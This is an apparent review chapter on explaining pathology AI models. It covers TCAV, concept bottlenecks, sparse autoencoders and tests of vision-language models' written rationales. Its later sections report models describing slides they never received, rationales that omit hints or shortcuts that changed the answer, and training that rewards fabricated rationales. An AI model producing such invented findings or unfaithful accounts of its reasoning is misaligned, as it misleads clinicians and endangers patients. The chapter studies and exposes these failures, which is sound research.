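Kaczmarzyk and colleagues copied lymphocyte tiles in melanoma slides to imitate lifileucel, a treatment that multiplies a patient's own lymphocytes and returns them to the body. With 100 copies, the predicted risk fell by more than half in 18% of the high-risk slides. They present this as a way to generate hypotheses about who might benefit, and the survival model they used ranked patients only slightly better than chance. Only a study of treated patients could show whether those patients would respond to the drug.

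## Describing what a model uses in pathologists' terms

A heatmap can show that a gland mattered to a model, and blanking out the gland can confirm it. Neither identifies what about the gland mattered, because its shape, nuclei and stain all occupy the same place on the slide. Innani and colleagues note that pathologists reason about features such as gland formation and immune infiltration, whereas a heatmap shows only which locations mattered and how much. Concept-based methods look for such features in the numbers inside the model. Some start from pathologists' list of concepts, while others start by finding patterns in the model, which pathologists then name.

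### Finding a concept's direction

The best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts from a list. At any layer of a network, each image becomes a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If images with cribriform glands lie mostly to one side of the others, the direction towards that side represents "cribriform". The method works as follows:

1. Pathologists collect images that show the concept, and software draws random images for comparison.
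2. The model processes both sets, and the researchers record the numbers at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector, $\mathbf{v}$.
4. For each slide of interest, the researchers calculate whether a small step along $\mathbf{v}$ would raise the output.
5. The TCAV score is the share of slides in which it would:

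$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_n)\cdot\mathbf{v}>0\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_n$ holds the numbers for slide $n$, and $f$ is the part of the model that turns them into an output.

Suppose a step in the cribriform direction raises the high-grade score in 72 of 100 high-grade prostate slides, so the TCAV score is 72%. The results for these slides are not independent, because the same direction is used for all of them and the model may respond to many of them in the same way. A meaningless direction can therefore also score far from 50%, even though 100 fair coin tosses would give 72 or more heads less than once in 10,000 tries.

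To allow for this, researchers build random concepts from images with no common theme and score them the same way. If 20 random concepts score between 41% and 60%, the cribriform result stands out, but if they score between 15% and 85%, it is not evidence that the model uses cribriform glands.

The score has two other weaknesses. It counts how often the output rises but not by how much, so 72 tiny rises count as much as 72 large ones. If only a linear classifier follows the chosen layer, as is common with foundation models, a concept raises the output either for every slide or for none. Every concept, including the random ones, then scores either 100% or 0%, and researchers have to compare the size of the effect instead.

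### Six concepts in breast cancer

In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) applied TCAV to three models. Each model predicted from H&E tiles whether a breast tumour would test positive for one biomarker: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) or HER2. After talking to breast pathologists, the team chose six concepts: low-grade cancer, high-grade cancer, lobular cancer, cancer still confined to the milk ducts, scar-like tissue beside the tumour, and immune cells within the tumour. They collected at least 100 tiles for each concept from 45 slides.

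The results mostly matched what pathologists already knew. ER-positive predictions were associated with low-grade cancer, and ER-negative ones with immune cells. PR-positive predictions were more strongly associated with low-grade and lobular cancer, and PR-negative ones with high-grade cancer. HER2-negative predictions were associated with low-grade and lobular cancer, but the HER2 model was often wrong, with a slide-level AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.86 for the ER model.

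Gamble and colleagues regard these matches as a step towards earning pathologists' trust, but a model can also use a familiar concept as a shortcut. The ER predictions that Dawood and colleagues tested were much weaker among grade 1 tumours, which suggests that the models relied partly on grade. A TCAV score can show that an ER model responds to grade, but not whether the model would still work among tumours of the same grade.

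The direction towards low-grade cancer may also partly represent the difference between tumour and normal tissue, because the random tiles came from all kinds of tissue. Separating low-grade tiles from high-grade ones would give a more specific direction.

In a different analysis from the same study, the team sorted tumour tiles into 25 groups by appearance, and five pathologists described ten tiles from each group without knowing the models' predictions. The models mostly predicted that tiles from mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, were ER-negative and PR-negative. This contradicts known pathology, because most such tumours are positive for both. The team suggests that the training data contained too few mucinous tumours, or that the receptor stains vary within them. TCAV could not have found this problem, because mucin was not among the six concepts.

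### Models that predict the concepts first

A concept-bottleneck model makes the concepts part of the calculation. One network scores each concept on a fixed list, and a second component predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}=g(x),\qquad \hat{y}=f(\hat{\mathbf{c}})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ holds the concept scores and $\hat{y}$ is the diagnosis. A pathologist who disagrees with the score for necrosis can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes a prostate cancer system, trained on the GleasonXAI dataset, that comes close to this design. The system predicts the features that pathologists cite as reasons for a Gleason pattern, the building block of the grade, and derives the pattern from them.

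The concept scores can still carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after. Suppose a necrosis score above 0.5 means that necrosis is present. Four slides have no necrosis. The two from hospital A score 0.1, and the two from hospital B score 0.3, so the network correctly classifies all four as free of necrosis. But if hospital B has more cancer, the second component can use a cut-off of 0.2 and classify both of B's slides as cancerous. The report would list necrosis as the reason, although the slides contain none and the hospital determined the answer.

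Training both parts together to get the diagnosis right encourages this leakage, especially if the listed concepts are not enough to make the diagnosis. Training them separately removes this cause of leakage, but the network's necrosis scores may still differ between hospitals by accident.

Developers can check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and seeing whether performance drops. In the example, all four slides would have a necrosis score of 0, and the difference between the hospitals would disappear. Rounding also discards legitimate information, such as how much necrosis there is, so a drop in performance doesn't prove leakage. For a more specific check, developers can test whether the concept scores identify the hospital better than pathologists' labels for the same concepts do.

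### Splitting an embedding into features

Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts. They address the problem that a single number in an embedding usually reflects several things at once. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024), Le, Shen and colleagues found that number 27 of the 384 in one foundation model's embedding was higher for larger cells, for cells that were not elongated, and for a purple rather than a red background.

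A sparse autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Consider an embedding of two numbers and a dictionary of three features: lymphocytes (1, 1), mucin (1, −1) and tissue folds (−1, 0). The embedding (3, 3) could be 3 parts lymphocytes, but 4 parts lymphocytes, 1 part mucin and 2 parts folds also add up to (3, 3). The autoencoder favors the first description because it uses fewer features.

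In practice, the software has to learn the dictionary as well. One version uses

$$\mathbf{c}=\text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_E\mathbf{h}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{W}_D\mathbf{c}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_E$ turns the embedding $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to 0. $\mathbf{W}_D$ holds the dictionary and rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close to $\mathbf{h}$ as possible. Instead of using TopK, Qin and colleagues penalise the total activation, which also keeps most entries at or near 0.

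PICASSO is probably the largest of these dictionaries for pathology. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained it on over 120 million tiles from 32 cancer types and described it in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a preprint from June 2026. It expands the 1,280 numbers of a Virchow2 embedding into 40,960 features, of which only 30 are active for any one tile. With 30 features per tile, it accounts for over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. About 10,000 of the features are active in more than one tile in a thousand.

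### What the features represent

Le and colleagues compared features with cell counts from separate software. One feature had a correlation of 0.7 with the count of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and under 0.1 with the count of any other cell type. The best single number in the original embedding had a correlation of only 0.29 with the plasma cell count. The best features for other cell types had weaker correlations, from 0.63 for lymphocytes to 0.21 for fibroblasts, which make connective tissue. Researchers who pick the best of 3,072 features are likely to find some correlation, but the same search in a model trained on ordinary photographs found only weak correlations.

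The dictionary also contained features for marker ink, blur and tissue folds, which makes it useful for finding shortcuts. Kim and colleagues created a shortcut by training a tumour classifier on tiles in which folds occurred with normal tissue. The classifier found 99% of tumours in similar tiles, but only 61% when the folds occurred with tumour instead. Setting five fold features to 0 raised this to 95% without retraining. Because that figure covers only tumours, the team would also need to show that the classifier still recognises normal tiles after the change. Having learned to associate folds with normal tissue, it may treat the absence of folds as a sign of tumour.

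Zafeiriou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to measure how much a prostate-grading model depends on named features. They trained the autoencoder partly on tissue in which three pathologists had outlined growth patterns. This linked 69 of its 2,048 features to six named patterns, including cribriform glands. The grading model receives all 2,048 features, so it isn't forced to rely on the named ones. The researchers set the named features to 0 and counted how many areas the model still assigned to each Gleason pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and in how often its features were active.

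| Gleason pattern | Change after removing its named features | Change after removing random features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The model clearly depends on the named features, but it still makes nearly half of its pattern 4 calls without them, so those calls must depend on something unnamed. A stricter control would remove random features that are equally active within tumours, since removing features active mainly in other tissue would affect the grade less anyway.

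### How researchers checked the labels

Someone has to name each feature, usually after looking at the tiles that activate it most. Kim and colleagues asked two pathologists to do this. For less obvious features, the pathologists also viewed generated images in which the feature grew gradually stronger.

*Histoscope* describes a blinded test in which two pathologists looked at panels of tiles, with each panel selected by one feature, and judged 82% of the panels to show a single thing. They agreed with the software on all 50 features it had labelled as having one meaning, but they also found a single meaning in 32 of the 38 it had labelled as mixed. These disagreements arose mostly because the software counted a structure found in several diagnostic classes as having several meanings.

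This result supports the features, but it is unclear how easily pathologists find a theme in any set of tiles. Showing them panels of randomly chosen tiles would help test this. The strongest examples can also mislead. A feature whose top tiles all show lymphocytes may also respond, though more weakly, to any small dark nuclei, so a label should fit tiles with moderate activation too.

Zafeiriou and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn different features. Their own maps of named patterns were mostly stable. Over seven runs, the AUROC of five of the six maps varied by less than 0.01, but that of comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. Every run used the pathologists' outlines, which helped to keep the named features consistent. Unnamed features have no such outlines, so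 researchers should check that an unnamed feature reappears in a second run before trying to interpret it.

### Cells, glands and regions

In *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, presented at the 2025 MICCAI conference, Xu, Hou and Chen used a hierarchy of visual concepts to evaluate foundation models. They had UNI, CONCH and Virchow distinguish adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous, from normal colon. Software divided each image into an average of 286 cells, four glands and two larger regions.

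The team first measured how well the models classified images at each level. It then estimated each structure's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output when added to different combinations of the other structures. To save computation, it used a small network that imitates the foundation model. Finally, it ran a deletion test on these structures. A higher deletion score means the prediction held up better.

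| Model | Accuracy: cells / glands / regions | Deletion score: cells / glands / regions |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 2.0% / 86.8% / 97.1% | 88.0 / 47.7 / 47.8 |
| CONCH | 8.3% / 98.2% / 99.0% | 80.5 / 74.3 / 61.8 |
| Virchow | 3.1% / 87.1% / 94.2% | 74.5 / 43.9 / 30.6 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger structures supply context that the models need. But the cell-level accuracies are strangely low, since guessing between two classes should give about 50%. All nine accuracy figures correspond to whole numbers of images out of 840, the number of adenomas in the test set (UNI's 2.0%, for example, is 17 of 840). The figures therefore probably cover only adenomas, and the models called nearly all of these normal at the cell level. A model that called every image an adenoma would score 100% on this measure. The models may have been reacting to the masking of everything between the cells, so their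 low scores don't show that cells contain little useful information.

The deletion scores are also ambiguous. The team interprets a high score to mean that a model combines evidence from many places, and a low score to mean that it relies on a few. But a high score can also mean that the ranking was poor, so the important structures were removed late. Removing structures in random order would help distinguish these explanations.

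### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Schirris and colleagues argue that a heatmap is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a statement in ordinary language that predicts what the model will do, and they want researchers to try to prove it wrong. They say a good explanation must be open to criticism, hard to change without losing its predictive power, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it.

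Researchers tested an explanation of how a model predicts risk in colorectal cancer. According to this explanation, disorderly tumour and invasion into fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. If the explanation is correct, including healthy glands in a tile should lower its score.

To check, the researchers found a place where connective tissue borders healthy glands. A tile on the connective tissue had a low risk score, and the score rose as they moved the tile sideways in small steps to include more of the glands. Glands elsewhere often had high scores too, so this part of the explanation was wrong. The model's attention may filter out healthy glands on most slides, but a slide with little tumour could receive a misleadingly high score.

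The claim about fat held up much better. In one example, the raw risk score rose from 6 to 11 as the tile included more fat cells mingled with tumour, and the results elsewhere were highly consistent. The 2021 survival model had highlighted the same contact between tumour and fat.

Moving a tile also removes tissue at the opposite edge, and the researchers chose the locations themselves. These tests can therefore refute a general claim, but they don't measure how often it holds. To measure this, Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It described each of 132 tiles, then used the description and a proposed explanation to predict whether the risk model had given a high or low score. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

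| Explanation | All 132 tiles | The 29 tiles with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes raise it, tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises it, lymphocytes lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation did little better than guessing, and reversing a sensible one reversed the result, so GPT-4o was following the explanations. But the detailed explanation did only slightly better than a single line about tumour and lymphocytes. Both left much of the model's behaviour unpredicted, though GPT-4o may have caused some of the errors. Even a successful explanation could name a feature that is only correlated with what the model uses, so researchers would still have to edit the slide to show that the model uses the named feature.

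### When no pathologist recognises the feature

All these methods depend on someone having words for what the model uses. Gamble and colleagues warn that people tend to see and describe only features they already know. The labeling procedure can reinforce this tendency. For PICASSO, Kim and colleagues asked the pathologists to find the dominant pattern in each set of tiles and describe it in standard terminology, so a new structure surrounded by lymphocytes could easily have been labeled "lymphocytes".

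One way to test a label is to give it to pathologists who have not seen the original tiles. They would look at pairs of new tiles from the same slide and choose the tile in each pair where the feature should be more active. If they are right only about half the time, the label doesn't describe what the feature responds to, even if it sounds sensible.

PICASSO's proposed discovery is a link between EGFR mutations in lung cancer and "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Two of the features that most influenced a model predicting the mutation corresponded to hobnailing. Pathologists already knew this appearance, but Kim and colleagues say its link to EGFR was previously unrecognised. Among 530 TCGA patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, which correspond to about 4% and 11% of the variation in mutation status. The first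 feature was also associated with EGFR gene activity in tissue measurements, but these came from only two patients.

That is enough for a hypothesis, but the autoencoder learned from TCGA slides and the correlations come from TCGA patients, so hospital signatures could have affected both. EGFR mutations are also more common in people who have never smoked, and their tumours may look different for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Kim and colleagues agree that the feature needs validation in independent patients.

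To establish a discovery, researchers would first need a written definition that pathologists can apply without the model, like the one for tumour cells touching fat. Pathologists who don't know the mutation results would then score hobnailing on new slides from hospitals outside TCGA, and their scores would have to agree. The scores would also have to predict the mutation among patients with the same hospital, smoking history and tumour grade. If the link disappeared within those groups, hobnailing would be a shortcut for whichever variable explained it.

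Pathologists may be unable to define some features even after studying many examples. Researchers could then run the software that measures such a feature, unchanged, on the new patients' slides and make the same comparisons within groups. A consistent result would show that the measurement is useful, but researchers would still not know what in the tissue it measures. They would find it harder to rule out a stain or scanning effect than with a structure that pathologists can see through a microscope, so the new slides would also need to include the same tissue stained and scanned in different laboratories.

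## When a model writes out its reasons

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces text, so it can write out its own reasons. With heatmaps, edited slides and learned features, a person has to put the reasons into words. Asked to grade a prostate biopsy, the model might answer "Gleason pattern 4" and add, as its rationale, that the glands are fused and cribriform. A pathologist can check whether the tissue has those features, but that doesn't show whether the model based its grade on them.

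### Why a rationale is another output

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the image into embeddings. A language model receives these together with the question and writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the image, the question and the text so far. If the rationale comes before the answer, the probability of the whole response is

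$$p(r,y\mid x,q)=\Big[\prod_{t}p(r_t\mid x,q,r_{<t})\Big]\;p(y\mid x,q,r)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $r_t$ the $t$-th token of the rationale $r$, $r_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $y$ the answer. The model generates the rationale and the answer by the same process, and the text doesn't record the billions of multiplications used to compute each token.

The last factor depends on $r$, so a rationale written first can influence the answer. But the factor also depends directly on $x$ and $q$, so the answer may be the same whatever the rationale contains. A researcher can check this by changing "fused glands" to "separate, well-formed glands" and letting the model continue. If the answer is still "pattern 4", it did not depend on that phrase. If the answer changes, the phrase mattered, but the model may have produced it because of the question's wording rather than the glands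 in the image. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

Innani and colleagues therefore evaluate explanations as outputs in their own right, without assuming that they reveal the model's internal reasoning. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the language model DeepSeek-R1, more hopefully treats the model's written reasoning as a way to see whether it reasons as medical experts do. Comparing the text with experts' reasoning is useful, but it measures the text's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning.

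### What the training rewards

Several pathology models of 2025 and 2026 learned to write diagnostic reasoning. In *Patho-R1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they trained one. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained it on 3.5 million pairs of images and text, then on 500,000 examples of written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples from image captions, without the images, because vision-language models that also received the images did no better. The examples therefore show how diagnostic reasoning is written, but the reasoning in them is based on captions rather than on the tissue itself.

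The last stage was reinforcement learning on 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In one version of Patho-R1, a response earns 1 if it has the required format and the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The software then compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group, which gives the response's advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$. Four invented responses, all in the right format, show what this encourages:

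| Answer | Rationale | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Describes the tissue accurately | 1 | +1 |
| Correct | Describes glands that are not there | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Describes the tissue accurately | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Describes glands that are not there | 0 | −1 |

If the answer is correct, training reinforces a rationale that describes glands that aren't there as strongly as an accurate one. Training for a second version of Patho-R1 also depends on the length of the response, but still not on the content of the rationale.

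Other developers reward the reasoning as well. *PathVLM-R1* (2025) describes one reward for the soundness of the reasoning steps and another for the final answer. *ReinPath* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward based on the meaning of the generated text. *PathReasoner-R1* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a map of linked medical facts, to connect findings in pathology reports to diagnoses. It then rewards reasoning that contains the medically appropriate entities. *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) replaces written examples of reasoning with rewards meant to mimic how pathologists reach decisions.

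Rewarding the reasoning may well make rationales more accurate, but it doesn't make them faithful, because a model can describe the tissue correctly and still base its answer on something else. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, propose a more suitable aim for training: the model should cite evidence in the tissue, change its answer when that evidence changes, and decline to answer when it is missing.

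### Grading the rationales behind correct answers

The most direct test of a rationale is to ask experts whether it is true. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. The researchers used 207 questions, 17 of them on pathology, from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They prompted GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians graded each part in their own specialties and could consult the journal's official explanation.

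GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without outside resources and 95.2% with them. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, about 60 of 169, came with a flawed rationale. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Only one physician graded each rationale in the main analysis. When other physicians regraded 34 internal-medicine cases, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so the less knowledgeable graders may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not have physicians' own rationales graded for comparison.

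The team collected GPT-4V's responses in October 2023 and March 2024, and the 35.5% does not apply to newer models. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study of six models including GPT-5, audited rationales and found the same kinds of fault, such as correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, the later steps often built on the mistake. The audit gives no rates for these faults, so it doesn't show whether flawed rationales have become less common.

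Grading a model's explanation can show that a stated reason is false, but not that a true reason produced the answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Mirage* by training a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. A radiologist could therefore approve an explanation even though the model had no X-ray to base it on.

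### Withholding the image

A simple test of whether an answer depends on the image is to ask the same question without it. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. With the images removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, as a hospital would want.

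Two studies from 2026 repeated the test in pathology. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 models on five sets of pathology questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested two models built for whole slides, SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA, on 1,227 questions about TCGA slides.

| Model | Questions | Correct with image | Correct without image | Baseline |
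|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 175 from NEJM | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Five pathology sets | 68.1% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Five pathology sets | 76.0% | 53.5% | 32.2% |
| Patho-R1 (7B) | Five pathology sets | 55.4% | 43.8% | 32.2% |
| SlideChat | 1,227 on TCGA slides | 74.8% | 74.4% | 40.7% |

The baseline is random guessing, except for SlideChat, where it is the score from always choosing the most common letter. GPT-5.4, the only model in the table released in 2026, also did much better than guessing when it was given no images.

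A model that answers correctly without the image isn't necessarily defective. The question may be easy to guess because it describes the patient in detail or the other options are unlikely. On a larger set of questions from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without images. Clinicians judged that set mostly solvable from the text, so doctors could probably answer many of those questions without the image too.

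Guessable questions explain only part of SlideChat's score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same questions, without slides, to the language model SlideChat was built from, and it scored 43.5%, barely above the baseline. About 31 points of SlideChat's score therefore came from patterns it had learned in training. Giving it another patient's slide made no measurable difference. If a slide contradicted the usual pattern, SlideChat would probably still give the usual answer. WSI-LLaVA lost a few points when the slide was missing or wrong, so its answers depended slightly on the slide.

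### What the drop in accuracy measures

The drop in accuracy without images doesn't necessarily measure how much a model uses them. On a question set called PathVQA, the smaller version of *PathoJev* (2026), a pathology model, scored 94.6% with images and 62.1% without. The larger version scored 95.1% with images and 86.2% without. The larger version may use the images just as much but guess better without them.

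The same problem affects a claim about pathology training. On a small test set from PathMMU, a collection of pathology questions, Patho-R1 scored 63.1% with images and 47.8% without. Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from, scored 51.6% and 30.5%. Images therefore added 15.3 points for Patho-R1, compared with 21.1 for Qwen2.5-VL. The 2026 study, which shares some authors with Patho-R1, calls this a "domain training illusion", in which accuracy rises without a matching rise in the use of images.

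However, a model that answers more questions correctly without the image has less room to improve when it is given the image. Images raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 21.1 points, about 30% of the 69.5% of questions it got wrong without them. Patho-R1 gained 15.3 points, about 29% of the 52.2% it got wrong without them. By this measure, pathology training barely changed the benefit from the image, although most of the rise in accuracy still came from better answers without images.

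A missing image can itself change how a model responds, so a further check is to replace the right image with an unrelated one. PathGen-LLaVA, another pathology model, scored 62.6% on the same PathMMU questions with the right images, 56.3% to 57.4% with unrelated images, and 51.4% with blank ones. About half of its improvement from blank images to the right ones therefore did not depend on what the right images showed. Patho-R1, by contrast, scored lower with unrelated images (about 44%) than with blank ones (47.8%).

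Gu and colleagues made a more demanding swap, replacing the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original questions and 51.7% on the altered ones. They conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But 51.7% is still well above guessing, so the new image often did change GPT-5's answer. Some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

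### Questions that the text cannot answer

The team behind the 18-model comparison tried to remove guessable questions from a new test called PathBind. They first discarded questions that language models could answer without images, and pathologists then reviewed the rest. The team also added questions based on a private teaching atlas. Gemini 3 Pro still got 54.2% right without images and GPT-5.4 got 50.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

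Asadi and colleagues filtered more strictly, removing every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of 1,042 microscopy questions. On these, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full set, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.2%, down from 68.8%. Guessing among five options would give 20%.

These low scores do not prove that the models cannot interpret microscopy. The filter also removes easy questions, and the remaining ones may be unusually hard or faulty. It discards many sound questions by chance, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about 49% of the time ($1-0.8^3$).

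*PathoJev* reports a better test, built from pairs of cases from the same TCGA cancer project in which the same statement is true of one case and false of the other. A model that ignores the image cannot tell the two apart. The AUROC within pairs was about 0.73 for both versions of PathoJev and 0.51 for a text-only control, so the images did influence the output. But the reason may not be medical, since two cases from one TCGA project can come from different hospitals and carry different site signatures.

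### Descriptions of images that do not exist

These tests all concern the answer, but withholding the image also tests the rationale. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without the images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, responded more than 60% of the time by describing visual details without expressing any doubt. With benchmark-style instructions in the prompt, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a pathology slide it had not received. It named diseases more often than it reported normal tissue or gave no diagnosis.

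A model can answer a question about a slide correctly without seeing the slide if the answer is guessable from the question. Guessability doesn't explain why a model would describe cells in a slide that nobody supplied. In a hospital, if an upload failed, such a model could write a confident report of carcinoma.

Asadi and colleagues, who tested models from 2025, found no noticeable difference between descriptions written with and without an image. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text whether a model invented its description. The experiment doesn't show that models also invent their descriptions when the image is present.

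### Altering the question

A model can also choose the right option because it recognises a familiar answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with text-only questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 questions. They asked each model to reason step by step through both versions of the questions.

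Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, dropped from 80.9% to 42.6%. Training a model to reason may therefore help, though these models differ in many other ways. The team ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the results don't apply directly to the general models of 2026.

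Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching, but it could also occur because the altered question is harder. Suppose a model considers one diagnosis 60% likely and the next best 30% likely. On the original question, it only has to pick the more likely one. Once that diagnosis is removed, it has to judge whether the second is likely enough to choose. Doctors might also do worse on such questions, but the study did not test them.

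In pathology, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made the same change to the questions about TCGA slides. SlideChat's accuracy fell from 74.8% to below the 40.7% baseline. Its answers did not depend on the slide, so it could hardly have ruled out the remaining options by examining the tissue. Neither SlideChat nor WSI-LLaVA had been trained to write out its reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that were, such as Patho-R1.

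Replacing the wrong options in a multiple-choice question can show whether a model relied on them to guess. Gu and colleagues did this with 175 NEJM questions, swapping in options from unrelated questions one at a time. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%, the rate for random guessing, once all four wrong options were new. Its above-chance accuracy without images had therefore depended on the original set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

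Even rewording a question can change a model's answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested four models, including SlideChat and Qwen3-VL, and found that paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of individual answers, though overall accuracy stayed about the same. A pathologist who worded the same question in two ways could therefore get two different diagnoses for one slide, each with a fluent rationale.

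Altered questions can show that a model's score depends on the options or the wording, but not whether a particular rationale is faithful. A model could accurately state the basis for its answer to both versions of a question and still get the harder one wrong.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's rationale by planting a hint. They ask a question twice, the second time adding a cue towards a particular wrong answer, such as "the referring surgeon suspects lymphoma". If the model switches to lymphoma, the researchers know the cue influenced the answer, so the rationale should mention it. A rationale that cites only the shape of the cells has left out something that changed the answer.

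As with edited slides, the test needs a control. Suppose a model first answers something other than lymphoma for 200 slides. Adding the hint switches 60 of those answers to lymphoma, while adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead switches 10. The hint then accounts for about 50 of the 60 switches. If 15 of the 60 rationales mention the hint, the rationales for at least 35 of the switches it caused leave it out.

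Asadi and colleagues found something similar without planting misleading hints. Merely mentioning the benchmark's name significantly increased the models' accuracy, so the name worked as a cue. When models answered without images, their rationales often described an image that would have justified the answer and did not mention any shortcut. This is evidence that rationales can omit what the model used, but it doesn't show how often this happens, as a planted-hint test would. The experiments were also not specific to pathology slides.

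A rationale is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer, even if everything in it is true. Mentioning the hint does not guarantee that the rationale is faithful, because the model might have given the same answer without it. A false label printed on the slide would be a clearer test than a surgeon's suspicion, which is legitimate clinical information that a pathologist would also take into account.

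Even if a model's rationale mentions the written hints that influenced its diagnosis, it might not mention a shortcut in the image. The model can repeat a surgeon's suspicion from the text, but it would have to find its own words for a slight purple tint from one hospital's stain. To test for that, researchers would have to change the stain, then check whether the diagnosis changes and whether the rationale mentions the colour.

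## Whether explanations help doctors catch wrong answers

Deleting tiles or planting a hint can show whether an explanation matches the model, but researchers have to test explanations on doctors to learn whether they help. The hope is that doctors who see an explanation will accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more often than doctors who see the output alone. An opinion piece in *The Pathologist* argues that visible reasoning is "harder to accept passively than a single probability score". The review *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* goes further and says explanations let pathologists detect shortcuts. But *Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (2020) warned that doctors could become overconfident in explanations and patients could come to harm.

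### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Between them, studies of explanations measure at least four things: whether doctors like the explanation (satisfaction), whether they believe the tool (trust), how often their final answers are right when they use it (accuracy), and how often they reject its wrong outputs (error detection). Many studies measure only one or two of these. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured trust, reliance and performance separately when clinicians estimated the length of a pregnancy from images.

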